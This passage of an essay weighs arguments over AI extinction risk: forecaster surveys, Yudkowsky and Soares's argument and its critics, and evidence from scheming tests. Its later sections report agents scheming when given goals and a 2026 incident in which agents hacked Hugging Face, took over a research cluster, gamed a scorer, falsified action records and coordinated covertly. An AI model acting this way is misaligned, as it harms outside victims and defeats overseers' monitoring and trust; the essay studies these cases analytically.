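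A crux can be expected to narrow the gap between two people's estimates only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. If they agreed on that, the expected gap would be no smaller than today's, because each person's current estimate is already the average of what they would think after each answer, weighted by its probability. A good crux must therefore be a question that will be settled soon and whose answer the two sides predict differently. Such questions were scarce. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction.

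One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do such things as copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would move them. The concerned participants would worry less if years of progress went by without one. For the median pair, the gap was 22.7 points, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap by about 1.2 points.

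A government that waits for these two groups to agree will therefore probably still be waiting in 2030. The estimate comes from only 22 people and takes one question at a time, and several answers together might narrow the disagreement more. Better questions may also exist. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 new ones. But the institute points out that if people knew of a question likely to bring them together, they would probably disagree less already, which is a reason to doubt that any single question will narrow the gap much.

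Waiting for evidence can be useful even if it doesn't bring the two sides closer. In the invented example, a finding of dangerous abilities makes both people more worried, even though it widens the gap between their estimates by two points. A government that looked only at the gap would wrongly conclude that it had learned nothing. Many of the sceptics also considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should produce the same policy response as a 25% chance.

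The institute also found that the two groups were uncertain about different things. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. A breakthrough in alignment research might therefore reassure people who are worried now without affecting the sceptics. Both groups found it highly informative to know whether their own peers would change their minds. If everyone is watching their colleagues in this way, opinion might stay the same for years and then shift quickly.

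### How much of the disagreement is about speed

The two groups agreed that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. But they gave very different dates for when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

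The two groups gave similar estimates of danger over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned participants 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery. The institute had both lengthened the period and added milder outcomes, so nobody can tell how much each change narrowed the gap. The estimates therefore don't establish that the groups disagree mainly about timing.

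Newer figures come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly since the summer of 2025. In May and June 2026, panellists estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from AI, with more than 10% of humanity dead within five years. They did so on the assumption that AI progress up to 2030 is slow, with AI as a capable assistant to human workers, and again on the assumption that it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

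| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose two people accept the risks in the last column and disagree only about how fast AI will progress. Ignoring intermediate speeds, one gives slow progress a 90% chance and rapid progress 10%, which makes the risk by 2100 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 2.8%. The other reverses the odds and gets 9.2%, about three times as high, even though they agree on how dangerous each speed would be. If the first were certain of slow progress and the second of rapid progress, their estimates would differ fivefold.

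This factor of five is a large part of the eightfold difference between the medians of AI experts and superforecasters in 2022, but a small part of the difference in the paired project. There, 20% is about 170 times 0.12%, and dividing by five still leaves a factor of more than thirty. The comparison is rough because the studies counted different outcomes. It may also understate the role of speed, because the panel's scenarios stop in 2030. Someone who expects slow progress until then might expect AI to overtake humanity in 2045 or in 2450, and the 2% has to cover both possibilities.

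The panellists' written reasons partly explain their remaining disagreement. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before then. Superforecasters thought a smaller disaster was likely, giving a median 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 62% among experts and 35% among the public.

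In 2025 the institute gave its panel scenarios for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and critics objected that even the slow one was ambitious. In that scenario, by the end of 2030, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panellists who expected less had no lower option. One of the researchers behind the panel replied that panellists only had to pick the scenario that matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

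The critics' stronger objection was that the institute had reported predicted vote shares as probabilities. It had asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, then published the average answers as probabilities of 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The two measures can differ. Suppose a panellist sees a 60% chance of progress so fast that all her colleagues will choose "rapid", and a 40% chance that none of them will. Her probability of rapid progress is 60%, but the most likely vote share is 100%, and it's unclear which number she should enter. The institute accepted the criticism and changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario.

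This correction does not change the catastrophe figures, because panellists gave them assuming that a scenario came true, regardless of how likely it was. But the 23% and 28% are unsuitable as weights for combining those figures into one overall risk. If the critics are right about the slow scenario, we can learn little from the 2% about a world in which AI stalls.

### Forecasters' records so far

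Some of the tournament's shorter-run questions now have answers, so we can check which group was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Four of the 38 concerned what AI could do, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
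| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On the Olympiad, the experts gave the actual outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. For anyone who had trusted the two groups equally about the pace of AI, this is a reason to lean towards the experts. But the four results are weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because the same general improvement in language models probably produced all of them.

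The experts were also too optimistic about other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. A general tendency to expect fast technical progress would have made forecasts more accurate on the AI questions but less accurate on this one. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple formula that assumed no change.

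The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run fears to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk were all close to zero. There were too few questions to show that good judgement and concern about AI are unrelated, but for now neither side can claim that the more accurate forecasters share its view. Short-run accuracy therefore lends little support to the superforecasters' 0.38% or the AI experts' 3%, even though the experts guessed better about mathematics.

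People who worry about AI do not seem to overestimate its progress in general. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, analysed forecasts that 421 people had made for 2025. Three-quarters of them saw a chance of more than 10% that AI able to do every task better than people would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high for a programming test (88% against an actual 80.9%), but too low for a hacking test (62% against 82%) and for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($16 billion against $30.4 billion). Those who expected AI to be better than people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later. Most of the forecasters came through the newsletter and social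 media of AI Digest, which ran the survey, so there was no unworried group to compare them with.

The institute's panel may also prove too cautious. In the spring of 2026, it forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, already close to both forecasts with more than seven months of the year left.

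Superforecasters are revising their views of AI faster than experts are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the same panellists' ratings, given nine months apart, of AI's importance by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap. If AI comes to outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work this century, the median superforecaster now expects that to happen in 2047, three years before the median expert does. Views moved more than they did in the debates about extinction, but the scale measures how much AI will matter, not whether it will do harm. In the same survey, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared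 with 57.5% of experts.

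## The argument from first principles

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debates distrusted theoretical arguments about AI, but Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on one. They argue from first principles, starting from general premises about intelligence, goals and training rather than from the frequency of past disasters or the authority of experts.

Stripped of the parables in their 2025 book, the argument has six premises:

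1. People can build superintelligence.
2. They may build it soon.
3. Training does not reliably give an AI system the goals its makers intend.
4. Most goals give a system reason to gain power and resist correction.
5. Humans would lose a conflict with a superintelligence.
6. Humans would get no second attempt.

The premise about timing affects only the date of the catastrophe and the time left to prevent it. The conclusion needs all the others.

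### Whether people can build it, and how soon

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nothing in physics keeps machines less intelligent than brains. Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, that they also cite aircraft and nuclear weapons as technologies that once seemed unattainable. The brain is far from any physical limit. Carlsmith (2021) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that it has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's clock can tick two billion times.

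A more serious doubt is whether a superintelligence would want anything. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why a machine couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of it. A system without goals would have no reason to seek power. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that they use "wanting" in a minimal sense. They say the chess program Stockfish wants to win because it defends its pieces and lays traps. Even if intelligent machines don't need goals, companies will probably build some that have them. Language models are not very goal-directed by themselves, as Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, but developers already put them inside larger systems that plan how to achieve a user's objective and carry out the plan. This is a good answer to Gallow because it depends only on what customers will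 pay for, not on the nature of intelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence at some point but don't give a date. They expect it because companies are trying to build it and because AI systems may take over AI research, which could speed up progress enormously. Whether progress would speed up that much depends on how hard each improvement is to find. If an AI system takes twelve months to design a better one, which takes six months to design the next, and the time keeps halving, the fourth successor arrives after 22.5 months and all later ones arrive within 24. But if each improvement is harder than the last and takes 50% longer, the fourth successor arrives after more than eight years.

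The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that defenders of the fast version have not justified the growth it requires. Carlsmith, who is much more worried than Thorstad, notes that some science needs physical experiments, which take time however fast the scientist thinks. Slow progress would give people longer to learn how to control a superintelligence, but it would not refute the book, since one built in 2090 could be as dangerous as one built in 2030.

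### What training puts into a system

Engineers build a language model by running an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers improve, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from reading those numbers what the model will do. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Training selects for behaviour, and very different goals can produce the same behaviour during training.

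Researchers have seen training go wrong in simple systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that put a bucket over its head because its designers had mistakenly rewarded it for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. Training can also go wrong when the reward is correct. In another experiment, an agent rewarded for opening chests with keys came to value the keys too. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

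Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on an analogy with evolution, which favoured ancestors who survived and reproduced but gave people a craving for ice cream. They conclude that an advanced AI system's preferences would be practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, think the analogy with evolution fails. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they point out that evolution can change only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so it is more like a child's learning than evolution. Someone raised where everybody considers lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too.

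Barnett and colleagues are right about the genome, which greatly weakens the analogy. But their own example is less reassuring than it looks, because medieval Europeans learned that interest was a sin, yet many of their bankers charged it anyway, disguised as a fee for exchanging currency.

Thorstad is optimistic for a different reason, because he thinks language models already understand morality fairly well. He told GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, and gave the right moral reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept this as evidence, because developers train chatbots repeatedly until they say that sort of thing. Carlsmith also separates understanding from motivation. He argues that a system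 built to lose at chess will not start trying to win as it gets smarter, even after it learns what people mean by "good". The conversation shows that GPT-4o knew the right answer, but testing whether it cared would require seeing how it behaved when it had something to gain by acting otherwise.

Thorstad's point about the degree of misalignment is harder to answer. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no cause for concern. The argument requires a system that cares so little about human beings, or so much about something else, that it would accept humans permanently losing power. Thorstad says that no known case of a misaligned goal comes close to this, and that many of the examples come from very simple systems. So there is good evidence that training is unreliable, but not that it fails badly enough to be fatal.

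### Why most goals would favour power

Instrumental convergence is the claim that most final goals give an agent reason to seek survival, resources and power. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. A robot that only wants to fetch coffee can't fetch it after someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. A system that wants to make paperclips has a reason to stop its makers from changing this aim, because with a different aim it would make fewer paperclips. A faulty system might therefore resist correction without any hatred of people or fear of death. (Philosophers dispute even the point about changing aims. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.)

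Gallow's main objection is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to get it because he would rather keep the time that would take. Likewise, a robot whose goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible would only delay itself by stopping to improve its own mind.

An agent might also seek only a little power. Thorstad uses himself as an example. He likes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about countries, which seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of foreigners.

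Some people reply that acquiring power would have so few drawbacks for a superintelligence that it would do so anyway. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says there would be few is already assuming something about what the agent wants. This is a fair answer to people who claim to know nothing about a superintelligence's goals.

Gallow also tested instrumental convergence mathematically. He imagined a superintelligent, perfectly rational agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asked what she would choose. In a single decision between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. But when she has more options, or a series of decisions, she is more likely to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires and give her more choices later. Gallow found no general bias towards survival,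 self-improvement, technology or resources.

Sia's tendency to favour having more choices can be strong, however. Suppose she has ten possible plans, nine of which begin with making money, and each plan is equally likely to suit her best. There is then a 90% chance that she begins by making money. Gallow accepts that she would favour keeping her choices open, but denies that this amounts to seeking power in the ordinary sense. This tendency can also conflict with her preference for leaving little to chance. When a critic asked which would be stronger in a particular case, Gallow replied that he had "no idea".

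In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove that most goals favour power. In a simplified version of their model, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states and stay in the one it prefers. If the three states are assigned rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in every possible order, shutting down is best in two of the six orders and entering the room is best in the other four. If the room had ten states, shutting down would be best in only one case in eleven. They proved more generally that keeping options open tends to be optimal under most ways of rearranging the rewards.

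Thorstad objects that we can learn little about what an agent will do with the values it has from what it would do if those values were rearranged. For example, he wants to help an old lady across the street, not rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more arrangements of his values that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

Thorstad also asks what would happen if engineers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland were big enough, the theorem would imply that most agents tend to go there. Either engineers have an easy way to keep dangerous AI systems harmless, or counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour. He has considerable sympathy for the view that a sophisticated agent would recognise the trick, in which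 case the counting argument fails.

But that does not affect the informal argument. A robot that wants coffee would avoid Dreamland, however many states it contains, because there is no coffee there.

Tarsney, replying to both Gallow and Thorstad, defends what he calls an element of truth in instrumental convergence. He shows that power is a convergent goal in several precise senses, but also that ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing its goals. For example, whether a newspaper or a laboratory gives its owner more power depends on what the owner wants to do. This problem shrinks as an agent comes closer to absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome it wanted. Convergence may therefore be of little use in predicting what today's systems will do, but much more useful for predicting the behavior of a system with a good chance of taking over.

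### Losing, and losing for good

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. The superintelligence could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use technology that nobody has yet imagined. Carlsmith suggests that a misaligned system could instead gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services, and could pay or persuade people to work for it.

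Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. The book includes a story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Better security at the AI company or the laboratories might have stopped Sable. By then the world may also contain billions of other capable AI agents, some of which could help people resist. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents might cooperate with each other instead. Their answer depends on training having failed for nearly all of the agents, so anyone who doubts the premise about training will doubt this answer too.

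Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there is no second attempt once an AI system becomes able to kill everyone. Engineers can learn from their mistakes before that point, but afterward their methods need to work "on the first try".

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp break. They note that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but not powerful enough to take over the world, and they argue that AI systems will pass through the same middle range. During that time, they say, people can notice and fix faults, as OpenAI did with successive language models from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to enslaving young dragons, which will roast their owners when they grow up, however fast they grow. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows what would make one safe.

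Carlsmith gives a better reason to worry about the middle range. A misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years because open disobedience would not yet be worth the risk, and engineers would see nothing to fix. But he also calls such deception "a fairly specific behavior" that needs a particular pattern of incentives and has to go unnoticed by people looking for it. Gradual progress makes a second attempt much more likely if dangerous faults appear in weaker systems, but it helps much less if they don't.

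### An easy prediction

Yudkowsky and Soares consider extinction an easy prediction, although they don't claim to know how it would happen. Anyone who plays the chess engine Stockfish can predict that they will lose without predicting a single move. Someone who could predict all its moves would play as well as Stockfish does. So it is a poor objection to say that nobody can explain exactly how a superintelligence would win.

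The chess analogy supports the premise that humans would lose a conflict with AI, but it isn't evidence that a conflict would happen, because the rules of chess make the players opponents from the start. It is also an imperfect guide to who would win, because both chess players start with the same pieces. A grandmaster with an extra queen should beat the chess engine Stockfish, and people would start with all the power stations, chip factories and armies.

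The chess analogy counts slightly against Yudkowsky and Soares on the question of goals, since Stockfish's makers wanted a program that plays to win and got one. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that winning at chess has an exact definition, unlike what is good for people. That is true, but it is a separate argument about training, and being certain to lose to Stockfish does not make that argument certain.

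A lottery would be a better analogy for the premise about goals. It is easy to predict that a ticket will lose without knowing the winning number, because almost every number loses. Humanity's fate would be just as easy to predict if an AI system's goals were a random draw from a vast range and nearly all of them were fatal to people. But the draw isn't random, because engineers reject systems that behave badly and test the rest in many situations. The prediction isn't easy unless one knows how much this improves the odds.

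### How Carlsmith reached 5%

Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later funded the debates between sceptics and concerned experts. In his 2021 report he divided a similar argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power would let them do. They could still fall well short of superintelligence.

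The table shows his credence in each premise, assuming all the premises above it are true. The other columns vary some of his numbers to show how the total changes.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | More optimistic | More pessimistic | More pessimistic, if people build such systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 65% | 100% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
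| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 15% | 80% | 80% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **1%** | **21%** | **40%** |

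Carlsmith's six numbers multiply to 5.1%. He gave the premise about safe systems only 40%, partly because he expected testing to reveal many problems in advance and companies to avoid products they couldn't trust. The trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith thought the world might still correct itself after a disaster of that size, so he put the chance that it would grow into a permanent loss of power at 40%. He included the last factor because he defines an existential catastrophe as a drastic loss in the value of humanity's future, and a future under AI control might conceivably be good. If permanent loss of power counts as an existential catastrophe by definition, that factor becomes 100% and the product rises to 5.4%.

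Changing only the difficulty of safe design and the chance that the damage keeps growing raises the total from 1% to 21%. Even at 100% each, the total would be only 32%. To reach 40%, the pessimist has to assume that such systems will be possible and that people will have strong incentives to build them, so the 40%, unlike the 1%, is conditional on powerful AI arriving.

When Carlsmith tried low and high inputs, his results also ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and he warned readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note he added to the report does not give a new number for each premise, but small increases would be enough. Raising the first five probabilities from 65%, 80%, 40%, 65% and 40% to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% doubles the result.

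### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

Yudkowsky calls this kind of calculation the "multiple-stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any single claim a very high probability, so dividing an argument into more steps makes it look weaker. The same argument gets a probability of 26% if it is divided into six steps at 80% each, and 7% if it is divided into twelve.

It is also hard to think clearly about a premise while assuming that every earlier one has come true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it, people would have learned that they were bad at controlling AI, and their chance of regaining control would be lower than it appears today.

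Carlsmith acknowledges both problems. He also accepts that his total is a lower bound, since AI systems could take power even if some of the six premises are false, and says he would add a percentage point or two. But he argues that stating a claim as a single premise can hide how many things have to happen for it to be true, a point he repeated in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He admits that this proves little, because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

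The forecaster Eli Lifland raises a more basic objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argues that Carlsmith asks what would have to happen for a catastrophe to occur, when he could have asked what would have to happen for humanity to become safe. The choice of question can greatly change the estimate. Suppose safety requires that researchers find a method of alignment, that every leading company uses it, that it keeps working as systems improve, and that nobody later abandons it. If each step has a 70% chance, given the ones before, the probability that humanity becomes safe is only 24%.

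Multiplication is correct in both cases if the conditional probabilities are right. But it can't show whether things go well unless several things go wrong, or go badly unless several things go right. That depends on what AI systems tend to do by default, so the dispute is again about training and power.

### Whether any evidence could count against it

More broadly, Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares make no predictions that anyone could check before it is too late. Millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that friendly behaviour is little evidence of a system's real goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker's homemade cookies are part of a plot to poison everyone in the office, which is possible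 but which nobody should believe without specific evidence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easy it would be to make systems with today's abilities friendly, and they call the pair's method closer to theology than to science.

Critics of the argument are right that a theory loses credibility if its defenders can explain every observation afterwards. But some of their own optimism is hard to test too. We would expect friendly chatbots if training works, but also if it works only while systems are too weak to gain anything by disobeying. The cookie example assumes that the colleague is an ordinary human being, whom most people have good reason to trust.

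Yudkowsky and Soares could answer much of the complaint by predicting how systems more capable than today's, but short of superintelligence, will behave. For instance, they might predict that more capable systems will disobey more often when there is no sign of monitoring. Researchers could test that prediction without risking anyone's life.

### How strong a conclusion the premises support

At a minimum, the argument can establish that an AI catastrophe is possible. This follows if people can build superintelligence, training sometimes fails badly, and people might not recover. None of the critics here has shown that any of these is impossible. But possibility alone gives a government no reason to prefer an estimate of 5% to one of 0.005%.

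Tarsney's partial defence supports a stronger claim, that capable agents tend to seek power unless training prevents it. If so, and if engineers can't verify before release that training has prevented it, nobody should be extremely confident that a new and very capable system is safe. Tarsney does not say how likely a catastrophe is, and he is unsure how hard it will be to remove the tendency. His conclusion still gives people a reason to ask developers for evidence of safety instead of waiting for critics to prove danger.

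Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a third conclusion, that catastrophe is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. An argument with six equally uncertain steps would reach that figure only if each step were about 99.9% likely. Yudkowsky would reject this calculation as another multiple-stage fallacy, but he would then need to show that nearly every other path also ends in disaster. The philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the book's critics, considers the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, and gives a range of 1% to 40%.

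Carlsmith's report gives another reason to doubt near-certainty. He argues that an AI system can be safe without sharing human values, as long as it does not seek power in unintended ways in the situations it actually meets. He returned to the subject in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists among the critiques of the book. If an AI with alien goals can be safe in practice, showing that training produces alien goals is not enough to show that everyone dies.

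General reasoning can support the claims that machines could outthink people and that power is useful for many purposes. But researchers need experiments to determine how closely training controls a system's goals and whether weak systems reveal the faults that would make strong ones dangerous, because both questions are about how AI systems behave.

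## What tests and incidents say about the premises

If the argument's premises about training and power are true, present models should already show the tendencies those premises describe. Measurements of ability give some evidence about how soon superintelligence might arrive. It is much harder to test whether humans would lose a conflict with a superintelligence or get a second attempt.

### Scheming in the laboratory

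*SchemeArena* (2026) tests how often AI agents scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue a goal against the wishes of the people in charge. Four of its seven set-ups measure whether agents tend to scheme, and the other three measure how good they are at it. To find out what triggers scheming, the researchers varied the pressure on the agents and whether their instructions included an explicit long-term goal.

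The goal accounted for most of the difference in how often agents schemed. Agents that had one schemed in about 74% of cases with OpenAI's o1, 76% with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 79% and 81% with two sizes of the Chinese model Qwen3. Rates elsewhere in these tests ranged from 22% to 32%.

This supports the premise that goals give a system reason to resist control, at least for agents that pursue a goal over many steps. It doesn't support the premise about training, because the researchers supplied the goal. They suspect that more goal-directed agents will one day pick up hidden objectives from much weaker cues, but their figures show no such trend. The smallest model schemed most often, though the differences are slight, and all four models were old by the time the paper appeared.

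*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. It says that researchers in both fields relied on anecdotes, often worked without control conditions or clear hypotheses, and had motives for seeing what they hoped to see. The paper does not call scheming impossible, or even unlikely in future models, and it exempts some studies from some of its criticisms. *SchemeArena* addresses the lack of control conditions by comparing agents with and without a goal. But its situations are still invented, and an agent told emphatically to pursue a goal may simply be obeying. The high rates should therefore only slightly increase confidence that agents will resist control when nobody has set them up to do so.

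### The Hugging Face incident

Nobody designed the July 2026 hacking tests to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents broke into Hugging Face and took a limited amount of private data. Some agents then gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, a group of linked computers, before the company began shutting the tests down on 19 July.

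OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

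The first explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) in July, was that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that many of the agents, whose tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, had already found the expected answers by cheating. These agents assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers. Wijk and colleagues write that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", so that the agents could fool it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents did not improve their scores by breaking into another company.

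This is strong evidence that training can produce goals nobody intended. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the agents tried to pass by whatever means they could find. Some agents refused to join in, and one wrote that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical". OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training then reinforced it. Thorstad's objection that many known examples of misaligned goals come from very simple systems is no longer sufficient. His other objection, that no known case is bad enough to be fatal, still holds.

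The incident gives more limited support to the premise about power. OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and information that might be useful to the whole group, which is behavior that instrumental convergence predicts. Agents also tried to falsify records of their actions, and succeeded in parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, always on a small scale. But they were trying to deceive a scorer, and the motive the investigators found does not require a wish to survive or rule.

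The evidence is mixed on whether people could recover from such failures. The agents' victims recovered. OpenAI had not switched on its usual monitoring for these tests, and it calculates that its current system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding its public products can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in this test.

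A hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs very many agents. If 700 of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack, seven still would. Those seven might achieve nothing, but the damage may not shrink in proportion, because a single agent set up the main message board that the others found and used.

OpenAI also had an early warning in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. But the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp what these findings meant. Barnett and colleagues had argued that gradual progress lets people notice and fix faults in time. The July incident supports their claim about noticing, because the fault appeared in a system too weak to do permanent harm, but fixing faults also requires people to act on what they notice.

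Wijk and colleagues' report has limits. They studied about a week of activity, had to leave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", and gave OpenAI the right to remove confidential information. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, although they stand by their conclusions.

In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the incidents involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, yet it did not discover or disclose them until months later. These four incidents add little to the evidence about goals, since the July incident had already shown what such agents might do. They are stronger evidence against the assumption that developers will notice faults quickly.

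### Training the faults out

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied how easily training can remove faults. They used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to find ways of correcting ten known faults in other AI models, including deception, power seeking, cheating on a measure of success, and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

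Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour and received a score on several tests of the fault. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on tests that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents did better than human experts on the seven faults for which 28 researchers had submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150.

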